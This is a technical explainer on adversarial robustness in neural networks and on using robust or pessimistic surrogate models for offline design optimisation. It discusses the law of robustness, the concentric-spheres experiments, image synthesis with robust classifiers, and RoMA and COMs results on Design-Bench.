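- The labels contain noise, so that even the best possible prediction has an average squared error σ² above zero.
- The model's training error is clearly below σ², which means it has memorised some of the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs, as happens on a high-dimensional sphere.
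- The parameters are not enormous, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

The proof starts by bounding the probability that one fixed function fits random labels. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant, so the probability that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

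Just fitting a million points in 100 dimensions takes about a million parameters, one for each point. At that size the bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √100 = 10. Reducing it to order 1 takes about 100 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that this many is roughly enough, by placing a bump of the right height on every training point and letting it fade to zero before the next one. Storing the bumps' positions and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 101 million.

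These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. With these constants, the proven lower bound for the million-parameter model is below 0.01, even if noise accounts for half the maximum possible label variance. The law describes how the required size grows with n and d, but it doesn't give a usable minimum for a particular model. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to inputs that don't satisfy isoperimetry.

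Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison of the law with experiments on real images "highly speculative". They guess that ImageNet photographs have a couple of orders of magnitude fewer effective dimensions than pixel values, and conclude that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate that ImageNet has about 40 effective dimensions. Multiplying that by its 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those existing networks.

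Bubeck and Sellke point out that a user can avoid needing a larger model by not fitting the noise, for instance by stopping training early. If the labels have no noise, their theorem doesn't apply, and a small smooth model may fit perfectly.

### Errors on two concentric spheres

Even when a small smooth model exists, training may not find it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.3. The true rule compares a point's distance from the centre with a threshold such as 1.15. This distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and there is no label noise.

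They trained a ReLU network in the ordinary way on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors with projected gradient ascent, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its class could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

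A simpler network shows how this happens. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. With a million training points, well over half of the 500 coefficients fell outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. A random point has a little of its length in every direction, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An adversary moves the point towards the directions where the coefficients are wrong. With a fresh supply of training points at every step, the same network did find a perfect solution, so the failure depends on the data as well as the model.

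Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound like the one for Gaussian noise. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this average distance is at most about 0.10.

The bound is much less restrictive for real data. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but is 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. The bound therefore leaves room to make MNIST networks more robust without making them more accurate.

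The spheres also show that one model can make both errors at once. In 2,000 dimensions, a model can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still be wrong only about once in 10¹⁴ random points. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attacks such a model in both ways. For example, a model might use half the coordinates and assign a point to the outer sphere if their combined length exceeds 0.81. This length is usually about 0.71 for inner points and 0.92 for outer ones. Stretching the ignored coordinates of an inner point by 0.38 moves it onto the outer sphere without changing the model's answer. Shifting length from an outer point's used coordinates to its ignored ones changes the answer after a move of 0.15, even though the point stays on the outer sphere. Making this model less sensitive to the coordinates it uses would not make it use the others.

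### Confidence far from the data

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of the network's confidence until it passed 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread through. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction, one of their measures is

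$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

which equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, about 250 for the most robust, and the search from noise had to travel farther. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to a person, except in a few classes of the most robust networks, where a horse, dog or deer was recognisable. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

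Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires bringing this dimension down to that of natural images. Their evidence is a correlation, and part of it may come from the method. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples keep nearly all of its 3,072 dimensions. The short search and the high dimension are therefore not fully independent findings. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on real photographs that they classify correctly.

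The results are mixed on whether local smoothing is enough. Nobody trained these networks to have a lower dimension, so training for robustness near photographs seems to have improved their behaviour far away too. But a network with 71% robust accuracy, among the best available, still confidently assigned noise to most classes. Local smoothing at present strengths has therefore not made networks trustworthy across the whole input space. The study didn't vary local smoothing on its own, so its results don't show whether more of it would. Someone who searches freely for high-scoring inputs needs a network that is trustworthy across the whole space, though a user who only classifies photographs may not.

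### Smoothness in a better representation

One reply to all these examples is that they measure distance in the wrong coordinates. A point on the outer sphere is typically 1.84 from another outer point but 1.64 from an inner one, so raw distance puts it closer to the wrong class. If we instead describe each point by its distance from the centre, every outer point is at 1.3 and every inner point is at 1, and a gently varying function separates them. Similarly, a description of how a molecule sits in a protein's pocket might put the two sides of an activity cliff far apart.

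Researchers have tested the reply on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) derives a feature from a graph that links nearby data points, and argues that it gives a nearly perfect classifier there, even under attack and with modest amounts of data. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues, in theory, that an idealised network that treats all rotations of a point alike would classify both spheres correctly and become uncertain away from them. The colour certificates of Kumar and colleagues apply the same approach successfully in practice, measuring distance by colour strength instead of by pixel. The relevant structure was simple in all three cases, but in the last two somebody had to know it in advance.

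Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the original classification task, because one labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify everything by nearest neighbour. A distance that falls short of this very demanding standard could still be much better than pixel distance.

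A learned representation adds another difficulty, because small changes to the pixels can change it sharply, and an adversary can exploit that. Tramèr and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from other researchers. In ordinary networks, it is easy to find two images that look like different classes to a person but have nearly the same internal representation, but the researchers found this much harder in adversarially trained networks. Training for smoothness in pixels may therefore produce a better representation, even though the final answers can still be too insensitive.

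## Why does optimising a learned model go wrong, and what could robustness repair?

The optimisation argument goes back to the "universal engineering machine" that Goodfellow described in his Berkeley lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016). An engineer trains a model to predict how well a design will perform, searches for the design with the highest prediction, and builds it. *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), a set of notes on a Stanford version of the lecture, gives the example of a network that learns to predict a car's speed from its blueprint. The engineer alters the blueprint until the predicted speed stops rising. The same procedure might yield a better chair, a faster computer chip or a new drug, but according to the notes it currently yields adversarial examples. Goodfellow ended the 2016 lecture by calling inputs from outside the training domain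 a bottleneck for model-based optimisation generally.

A design x has true performance f*(x), which a surrogate model predicts as f(x). *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) points out that f may be accurate only near the training data. Maximising f may therefore not find the design with the best true performance.

### The designer as attacker

The simplest search starts from a design in the dataset and repeatedly takes a small step up the gradient of the prediction:

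$$x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\eta\,\nabla_x f(x^{t})$$

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The attacker takes small steps up the gradient of log p(gibbon | x), where p(gibbon | x) is the probability that the network gives to "gibbon". This is the same update with a different f. Attackers usually also limit the size of the change by pulling the image back whenever it leaves a norm ball. Designers usually omit this limit, but their search is otherwise the same as the attack.

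The designer, unlike the attacker, wants the high prediction to be true. But the prediction is the truth plus an error, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla f=\nabla f^{*}+\nabla\,(f-f^{*})$$

An optimiser can raise a learned model's prediction by increasing the true value, which gives a better design, or by increasing the model's error, which gives a design whose predicted value is too high. The designer sees only the sum of the true value and the error. An attacker restricted to a small norm ball can hardly change the true value, so nearly all of the increase in the prediction is error.

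A surrogate with no errors on its dataset can still lead the search in a poor direction. Suppose a design consists of 10,000 numbers, of which only 100 vary in the dataset. The true score is a weighted sum of those 100, with weights whose ℓ2 length is 1, and the surrogate has learned these weights exactly. The other 9,900 numbers have no effect on the true score. Because they never vary in the dataset, training gives no information about their weights, and each weight keeps a small random value of typical size 0.03. Together these 9,900 weights have length 0.03 × √9,900 ≈ 2.98, so the whole weight vector has length √(1 + 8.91) ≈ 3.15. If the designer moves one unit up the surrogate's gradient, the predicted score rises by 3.15 but the true score rises by only 1/3.15, or 0.32. A unit step in the best direction would have raised the true score by 1.

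Adversarial training fixes this example. An ℓ2 adversary can do more damage when the weight vector is longer, and the idle weights contribute nothing to accuracy, so training removes them. Ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would remove them too. Goodfellow's slides describe adversarial training of linear models as very similar to weight decay. A neural network is harder because its gradient changes with the input.

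### The highest prediction is usually too high

The highest of a model's predictions tends to be too high, even if the model's errors average zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. This average rises to 1.54 with 10 options, 3.24 with 1,000 and 4.86 with a million.

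The general fact is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat v_i\Big]\;\ge\;\max_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v_i\big]$$

where v̂ᵢ is the estimate for option i. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the same inequality to someone who picks the decision with the lowest average cost on a sample of data, and relates the resulting optimism to overfitting. When a network overfits, training has chosen parameters that suit the noise in the sample. A design search can similarly choose an input that suits the errors in the network.

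An overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) considers an experimenter who tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best result. That result overstates how well the treatment will do, but an experimenter who only wants the best treatment loses nothing as long as the chosen one really is the best. Simply picking the highest estimate should therefore work well for this purpose, according to the paper. In the example of three equal options, the analyst's choice does worse than estimated, but no other option would have been better.

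The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose that a designer has 10 familiar designs with a true score of 1 and an error of 0.1, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones with a true score of 0 and an error of 1. The highest prediction averages about 1.15 among the familiar designs and 3.24 among the unfamiliar ones. The search will almost always pick an unfamiliar design and get a score of 0 instead of 1. Surrogates tend to create this situation, because they are usually least accurate far from their training data. (Real errors aren't independent, since similar designs share them, so a million slightly different blueprints are worth far fewer than a million draws. A gradient search doesn't depend on lucky draws, though, because it follows the slope of the error directly.)

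Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically and mix it with a prior estimate. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate v̂ has an error of standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

$$\frac{\tau^2\,\hat v+\sigma^2\,m}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With m = 0 and τ = 1, a familiar design with a prediction of 1.2 and an error of 0.1 drops only to 1.19. An unfamiliar one with a prediction of 3 and an error of 3 drops to 0.30, so the familiar design now scores higher. This correction requires knowing the size of each design's error, but an ordinary neural network gives only the prediction. Robust training is instead meant to make the errors smaller.

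### How wrong can the surrogate be?

A surrogate that changes slowly can't go far wrong close to a design it predicts well. Let x be the design that the search picks and x₀ the nearest design in the dataset, a distance d away. Suppose that the surrogate's error at x₀ is at most e, and that f and f* have Lipschitz constants L and L*. The error at x splits into three parts:

$$|f(x)-f^{*}(x)|\le|f(x)-f(x_0)|+|f(x_0)-f^{*}(x_0)|+|f^{*}(x_0)-f^{*}(x)|$$

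The prediction changes by at most Ld between the two designs, and the truth changes by at most L*d, so

$$|f(x)-f^{*}(x)|\le e+(L+L^{*})\,d$$

With e = 0.1, d = 0.5 and L* = 1, a surrogate with L = 20 can be wrong by as much as 0.1 + 21 × 0.5 = 10.6. With L = 2, the limit is 1.6.

Reducing L further brings little benefit. A surrogate with L = 0 would predict the same score for every design and could still be wrong by 0.6. Also, e rises once L falls below the steepness of the true function, just as a smooth model has to mispredict an activity cliff.

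The bound also can't prove that a new design is an improvement. Subtracting the largest possible error from the prediction gives a guaranteed score of f(x) − e − (L + L*)d. But the prediction can't exceed f*(x₀) + e + Ld, so the guaranteed score is at most

$$f^{*}(x_0)-L^{*}d$$

which is below the true score of the old design. The guarantee limits how disappointed the engineer can be, and any expectation of improvement has to rest on the surrogate being roughly right about which direction is up. Smoothness doesn't ensure that either. Halving every prediction halves L but leaves the search with the same favourite design.

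*Combining Lipschitz and RBF Surrogate Models for High-dimensional Computationally Expensive Problems* (2022) uses a related lower bound for a different purpose. From each measured point, the method draws lines that fall away at a slope of L*, and it takes the highest line at each place as a lower limit on the true function. The aim is to find a low value, so the method takes new measurements far from existing ones, where the limit is low. An engineer who wants a high score and can't measure anything new would treat the same limit as the guaranteed score, which is highest at the best design already in the dataset.

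The paper also points out that someone who doesn't know the true function is unlikely to know its Lipschitz constant, L*. The steepest slope between any two measured designs gives only a lower bound on L*.

### Short training radius, long search

The bound grows in proportion to d, and adversarial training affects the surrogate directly only within ε of the data. Suppose that training lowers the surrogate's slope from 20 to 2 within ε = 0.05 of each training design and leaves it at 20 elsewhere. On a straight path of length 0.5 from x₀ to x, the first 0.05 is smooth and the remaining 0.45 may not be. The bound becomes

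$$0.1+2\times0.05+20\times0.45+1\times0.5=9.7$$

which is hardly better than 10.6. If the search had stopped at a distance of 0.05, the same training would have cut the bound from 1.15 to 0.25. These are worst cases, and smoothness near the data may spread further in practice, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) designed *RoMA* to address this gap. They note that gradient ascent on a network easily finds adversarial examples, and that smoothing the network at its training data leaves it unreliable for candidates far from that data. Before each step of the search, their method therefore adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the slope at the current candidate without changing the prediction there much. The adjustment uses no new measurements, so it doesn't reveal whether the network already overrates the candidate.

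Some of the error may be impossible for any training method to remove. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) relates this irreducible error to the distance between near-optimal designs and the training data, and finds cases in which offline optimisation is "fundamentally unreliable". It also questions the common assumption that a surrogate with a low average squared error on the available data will lead to good designs. Most designs in the dataset may be mediocre, so a low average error does not guarantee that the surrogate ranks the best designs correctly, which is what the search depends on.

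### Drawing pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the design search on images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, so anyone can see whether the result is good. They chose a class, such as a breed of dog, and searched for an image that a classifier would score highly for that class.

With an ordinary classifier, this search raises the score through changes that are invisible or look like noise. To get recognisable pictures from ordinary classifiers, earlier researchers had to add either rules about what natural images look like or a second network that had learned this. Santurkar and colleagues instead used a ResNet-50 they had trained adversarially in ℓ2, with ε = 3 for ImageNet.

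To make a picture, they calculated the average of the class's training images and how their pixels vary together, then drew a random image from a Gaussian with those properties, which gave a coloured blur. From there they took 60 gradient steps of length 1 towards a higher score for the class, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting blur. The results were recognisable animals and objects, and the samples shown in the paper were chosen at random.

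The search radius of 40 is about 13 times the training radius. On CIFAR-10, the search radius was 30 and the training radius was 0.5. This is good evidence that adversarial training can improve a network's gradients well beyond its perturbation set, which is consistent with the error bound but not guaranteed by it. It also seems to conflict with Salvatore and colleagues' finding that even very robust networks confidently assign noise to most classes. Salvatore and colleagues' search began from pure noise and stopped as soon as confidence passed 90%, whereas Santurkar and colleagues began from a blur with the colours and broad layout of the class and kept optimising. The starting point may therefore matter a lot.

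The table gives Inception Scores, for which higher is better. The score comes from another classifier, Inception, and is high when Inception gives one class a high probability for each picture and the pictures cover many classes. BigGAN and WGAN-GP are image generators trained to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones, while that network is trained to tell them apart.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
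|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 331.9 | 11.2 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 9.2 |
| WGAN-GP | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 7.5 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN, then the best generator, on Inception Score. But it did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real pictures by their activations in the Inception network. BigGAN scored 7.4 and the robust classifier 36.0 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the classifier's pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so Inception may be overconfident about them. The scores don't include pictures made from an ordinary classifier, so they can't measure how much robustness helped, and the evidence for that is visual.

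The classifier used to make these pictures was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so a model can evidently be useful to optimise against even if it classifies photographs poorly. Clean accuracy does not measure this usefulness. *MAGIC* (2022) later used a classifier trained with a smaller ε, which keeps accuracy high, and added a generative network to restrict the possible pictures.

A search will exploit spurious cues that a model has learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras, then tried to turn zebras into horses by raising the "horse" score. This worked with an ℓ2-trained classifier but didn't produce plausible horses with an ℓ∞-trained one, which had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky.

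### Robust classifiers as guides

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. To steer it towards a chosen class y, a program can add the gradient of a classifier's score at every step:

$$s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t,t)$$

Here x_t is the half-finished picture, t indicates how much noise it still contains, and s sets how hard the classifier pushes.

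Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, argue that ordinary classifiers guide image synthesis poorly because their training doesn't control their gradients. A classifier's loss depends on its answers at the training images, so adding a fine ripple that is zero at each of those images could change the gradients completely without changing the loss. They add that such a change would affect the loss in adversarial training, because the attack follows the gradient. This is true of large ripples, but small, steep ones like the one in 5 + sin(1000x) barely affect the loss even under attack.

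They trained a classifier on 128 by 128 ImageNet images. For each training image, they added a random amount of noise and then attacked the noisy version in ℓ2 with ε = 0.5, stopping as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without this early stop, the noise and attack together could overwhelm the classifier early in training.

The table compares three ways of running the same diffusion model, which already receives the class label. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

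| Guide | Precision | Recall | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Guidance with the robust classifier gave more realistic but less varied pictures than guidance with the ordinary one. Because FID relies on Inception, which the guidance might be fooling, Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of pictures. Each pair contained one picture made with each classifier, from the same class and random seed. People modestly preferred the robust classifier's pictures. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured them, 32.4% favoured the ordinary classifier's, and the rest rated the two equal.

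Measured by FID, the ordinary classifier produced nearly all of the improvement over using no guide. This is surprising if its gradients are as meaningless as they look when it is used alone. One reason may be that this classifier was trained on noisy images, which is known to make gradients somewhat more meaningful. The diffusion model probably also helps by pulling the picture back towards natural images at every step, which stops the classifier from pushing it far into regions where the classifier's score is meaningless. In the error bound, the diffusion model reduces d, which leaves less error for a robust classifier to remove by reducing L.

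### What carries over from pictures to other designs?

The picture experiments show that the same search procedure can go badly with one model and well with another, even when both learned from the same kind of data. This supports the diagnosis behind the optimisation argument. It is weaker evidence for a universal engineering machine, because drawing a dog is in several ways easier than inventing a faster car.

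A good picture of a dog resembles the dogs in the training set, so the search for one should end up among ordinary examples. But an engineer wants a design that outperforms everything in the dataset, so the search has to leave the region where the surrogate has been accurate. The engineer also needs the surrogate to rank the best candidates correctly, whereas a picture only has to be recognisable, even if the predicted probability of "dog" is inaccurate or the wrong dog gets the higher score.

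The perturbation set also suits images. A faint change to every pixel almost never turns one animal into another, so a classifier that ignores such changes usually loses little that matters to a person. For molecules, the perturbation set may include edits that cross an activity cliff, where a small change in structure causes a large change in activity.

Finally, a person can reject a bad picture at a glance, but a bad molecule or aircraft part may look reasonable. An engineer could check the design with a second learned model. The high Inception Scores are a reason for caution, because an input that causes an error in one network often causes one in another, and their errors may be most similar where neither has any data.

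## Do smoother or adversarially trained surrogates find better designs?

Engineers often have old measurements but can't take new ones while they search for a better design. Offline model-based optimisation handles this by searching with a surrogate trained on a fixed dataset. Several groups have proposed ways to stop the search from exploiting the surrogate's errors. Most test their methods on the same set of problems, which makes their results easier to compare, though comparing them is still harder than it looks.

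### How Design-Bench scores a design

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) contains eight tasks. In TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10, a design is a DNA sequence of eight or ten bases, and the score is how strongly a particular protein binds to it. In Superconductor, a design is a chemical formula, written as the amounts of 86 elements, and the score is the material's critical temperature. Ant and D'Kitty are simulated four-legged robots, and a design sets the size, angle and position of their limbs. In Hopper, a design is the 5,126 weights of a small network that controls a hopping robot. In ChEMBL, a design is a drug-like molecule, and in NAS it is the layout of an image classifier.

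The benchmark's training data leaves out many of the best designs, to leave room for improvement. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) trains the surrogate on only the lower-scoring half of the sequences in TF Bind 8, the lowest-scoring 80% of the superconductors and the lowest-scoring 40% of the robot bodies.

A search can find a better design than any in its dataset by combining parts of different designs. Suppose the true score is −x² − y², and the dataset contains the designs (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both score −9. A surrogate that has learned how x and y each affect the score can lead the search to (0, 0), which scores 0.

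Each method proposes 128 designs, and its result is the score of the best one, averaged over several runs. On the usual scale, 0 is the worst score in the full dataset and 1 is the best, including the hidden designs. Scoring only the best design favours methods whose designs vary a lot. Suppose one method's designs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another's average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 128 normal draws is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the first method scores about 1.02 and the second about 0.83. A laboratory that can build only one design should still prefer the second method, because its designs are better on average.

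Beating the best design in the dataset can also be easy. On TF Bind 8, that design scores 0.439, but about half of all possible sequences score higher because the benchmark leaves the top half out of the dataset. The best of 128 random guesses would typically be in the top 1% of all sequences.

The benchmark scores DNA designs by looking up real measurements and robot designs by running a simulator. For Superconductor and ChEMBL, the "true" score comes from another learned model, a random forest. The superconductor forest ranks held-out materials well (a rank correlation of 0.92), but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on the extreme materials a search produces. A random forest also averages scores from its training data, so it can't score a material above the highest value in that data, even if the material is really better.

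### RoMA: training for stability

Yu and colleagues designed RoMA to keep the surrogate smooth both near the data and along the path of the search. In the first stage, they train it on noisy designs with slightly altered weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde\theta\in B(\theta)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\delta}\Big[\big(f(x+\delta;\tilde\theta)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

Here f(x; θ) is the prediction of a surrogate with weights θ, and δ is Gaussian noise. B(θ) is the set of all weights in which each layer differs from its value in θ by at most 0.05% or 0.5% of its size, depending on the task. At each training step, the program takes 20 gradient steps to find the worst weights in B(θ), computes the gradient of the loss there, and applies it to the original weights.

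A linear surrogate with weights w shows what the noise does. With noise of standard deviation σ, its average squared error on an example is

$$(w^\top x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

so noise acts as a penalty on the slope. It would remove the idle weights that misled the search in the previous section's example.

Altering the weights serves a similar purpose, because a slight change to a network's first layer has much the same effect as a slight change to its input. A surrogate whose predictions change little when its weights are altered should therefore also be less sensitive to changes in the design. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* likewise penalises surrogates whose predictions are sensitive to small changes in their weights.

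RoMA has the same aim as adversarial training but is not quite the same method. Yu and colleagues started from a method that attacks both weights and inputs, but they replaced the attack on inputs with random noise because training was much more stable.

The second stage is the adjustment during the search that the previous section described. Before each move from the current candidate x_t, the program looks within B(θ) for weights that minimise

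$$\big\|\nabla_x f(x_t;\tilde\theta)\big\|+\alpha\big(f(x_t;\tilde\theta)-f(x_t;\theta_{t-1})\big)^2$$

The gradient term flattens the surrogate at the candidate, and the squared term keeps its prediction there from changing much. The program then moves the candidate up the adjusted surrogate's gradient. It does both steps 300 times.

Any benefit from flattening the surrogate probably comes mainly from steps in a better direction, rather than from shorter steps. Yu and colleagues move the candidate with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would hardly change the path.

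RoMA also contains a brake that has nothing to do with smoothness. The step size at x_t is

$$\eta_t=\eta_0\left(1-\frac{f(x_t;\theta_t)-y_0}{N s}\right)$$

where y₀ is the score of the starting design, s is the standard deviation of scores in the dataset, and N is a constant of about 4 or more. With N = 4, the steps are half as long once the prediction has risen by two standard deviations, and they stop at four. The search therefore slows down when its predictions become too good to be true.

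### COMs: training for pessimism

The conservative objective models (COMs) of Trabucco and colleagues lower the surrogate's predictions in the places where a search is likely to go. Let x_T be the design that 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate reach from a training design x. The loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\Big)$$

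with all averages over the training data. At each training step, the program climbs from a batch of designs and then updates the weights to fit the measured scores, lower the predictions at the endpoints and raise them at the starting points. Without the last part, the surrogate would come to underestimate the training designs too.

The number α sets the strength of the pessimism. If it is too small, the surrogate still overestimates the scores of the endpoints, but if it is too large, every move away from the data lowers the prediction and the search stays where it started. The right value depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues fix a limit τ instead. During training, they adjust α automatically to keep the average prediction at the endpoints no more than τ above the average on the training data. For tasks with continuous designs they use τ = 0.5, with scores rescaled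 to a standard deviation of 1, so the surrogate can still predict a modest improvement on average.

The final search starts from the best designs in the dataset and takes as many steps as the climbs during training. This addresses the mismatch between a short training radius and a long search.

Trabucco and colleagues also prove that if α is large enough, the surrogate's predictions at the endpoints are on average no higher than the true scores:

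$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[f^{*}(x_T)\big]$$

The proof assumes, among other things, that the network behaves like an extremely wide one, whose predictions respond almost linearly to small changes in the weights. The result holds only on average, so the model can still overrate individual designs. If two endpoints both have a true score of 0 and predictions of −3 and 2, the inequality holds, but a search that picks the higher prediction chooses a design overrated by 2. The experiments also fix τ, which doesn't ensure that α is as large as the proof requires.

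### Stability and pessimism are different properties

A stable surrogate gives similar predictions for similar designs, whether the true score goes up or down. This is adversarial robustness in the usual sense. A pessimistic surrogate only has to avoid overestimating scores, and its predictions may drop sharply as soon as a design falls outside the training data. The COMs proof assumes that the surrogate can be much steeper than the true function, which is the opposite of what RoMA is designed to achieve.

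The difference matters most when the true objective function is steep. Trabucco and colleagues warn that smoothing may not help then, but low predictions may still keep the search away from bad designs. In the D'Kitty task, for example, a small change to the angle of one leg can ruin the robot's performance, much as a small edit can ruin a molecule at an activity cliff.

In practice, the two kinds of training overlap. Suppose the climb in COMs consisted of one short step of size η. The rise in the prediction would then be

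$$f\big(x+\eta\nabla f(x)\big)-f(x)\approx\eta\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

so the pessimism term would be a penalty on the squared slope at the training data. Over 50 steps the resemblance is looser, but a surrogate that can't rise far along its own gradient has to be fairly flat in that direction. A good result for COMs is therefore not purely a result for pessimism.

### Results against plain gradient ascent

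The table gives the Design-Bench scores that Trabucco and colleagues report. The ensemble column comes from gradient ascent on the average prediction of five surrogates.

| Task | Best in dataset | Gradient ascent | Ensemble | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.652 | 0.633 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
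| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.439 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 2.056 |

Ant shows how badly a plain search can go wrong. It started from the 128 best designs in the dataset and followed the predictions upwards for 200 steps, and the best of the resulting robots scored about half as much as the best one it started with. COMs avoided this and reached 0.944. On Superconductor, however, plain ascent did clearly better than COMs, so pessimism can also prevent a search from finding improvements that the surrogate had correctly predicted. (The score there comes from a random forest, so this may not hold for real materials.)

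The COMs paper reports averages over seven tasks, five of which are in this table. COMs scored 0.985, the ensemble 0.852 and plain ascent 0.750, so the ensemble, which averages five ordinary surrogates, achieved over 40% of COMs' gain over plain ascent. COMs' entire lead comes from Ant and Hopper. On the other five tasks, COMs averaged 0.78 and both alternatives averaged 0.79.

Those averages use the best of 128 designs. COMs' median design scored 0.519 on Ant, 0.885 on D'Kitty and 0.375 on Hopper. That is worse than the best design already in the dataset on Ant and Hopper, and about the same on D'Kitty. Plain ascent's median design scored much lower, at 0.134, 0.509 and 0.092.

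Part of COMs' advantage may come from taking 50 steps instead of 200. When Trabucco and colleagues varied the number of steps, the plain surrogate did well at a hand-picked stopping point and then deteriorated, while COMs stayed near its best. This is useful because an engineer who can't test designs during the search doesn't know when to stop. They also report that a higher τ made the search more stable, which is harder to explain, because a higher τ is a looser limit and should make the surrogate less pessimistic.

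Yu and colleagues tested RoMA on six tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. On a scale where the best design in the dataset scores 1, RoMA averaged 1.705, COMs 1.589 and plain ascent 1.237. RoMA beat plain ascent on five tasks, and on D'Kitty the difference was well within the variation between runs. RoMA's median designs were also better, averaging 1.103 against 0.862. But the baseline scores came from earlier papers, and plain ascent used an ensemble, so the gap reflects differences in the networks and the search as well as the smoothing.

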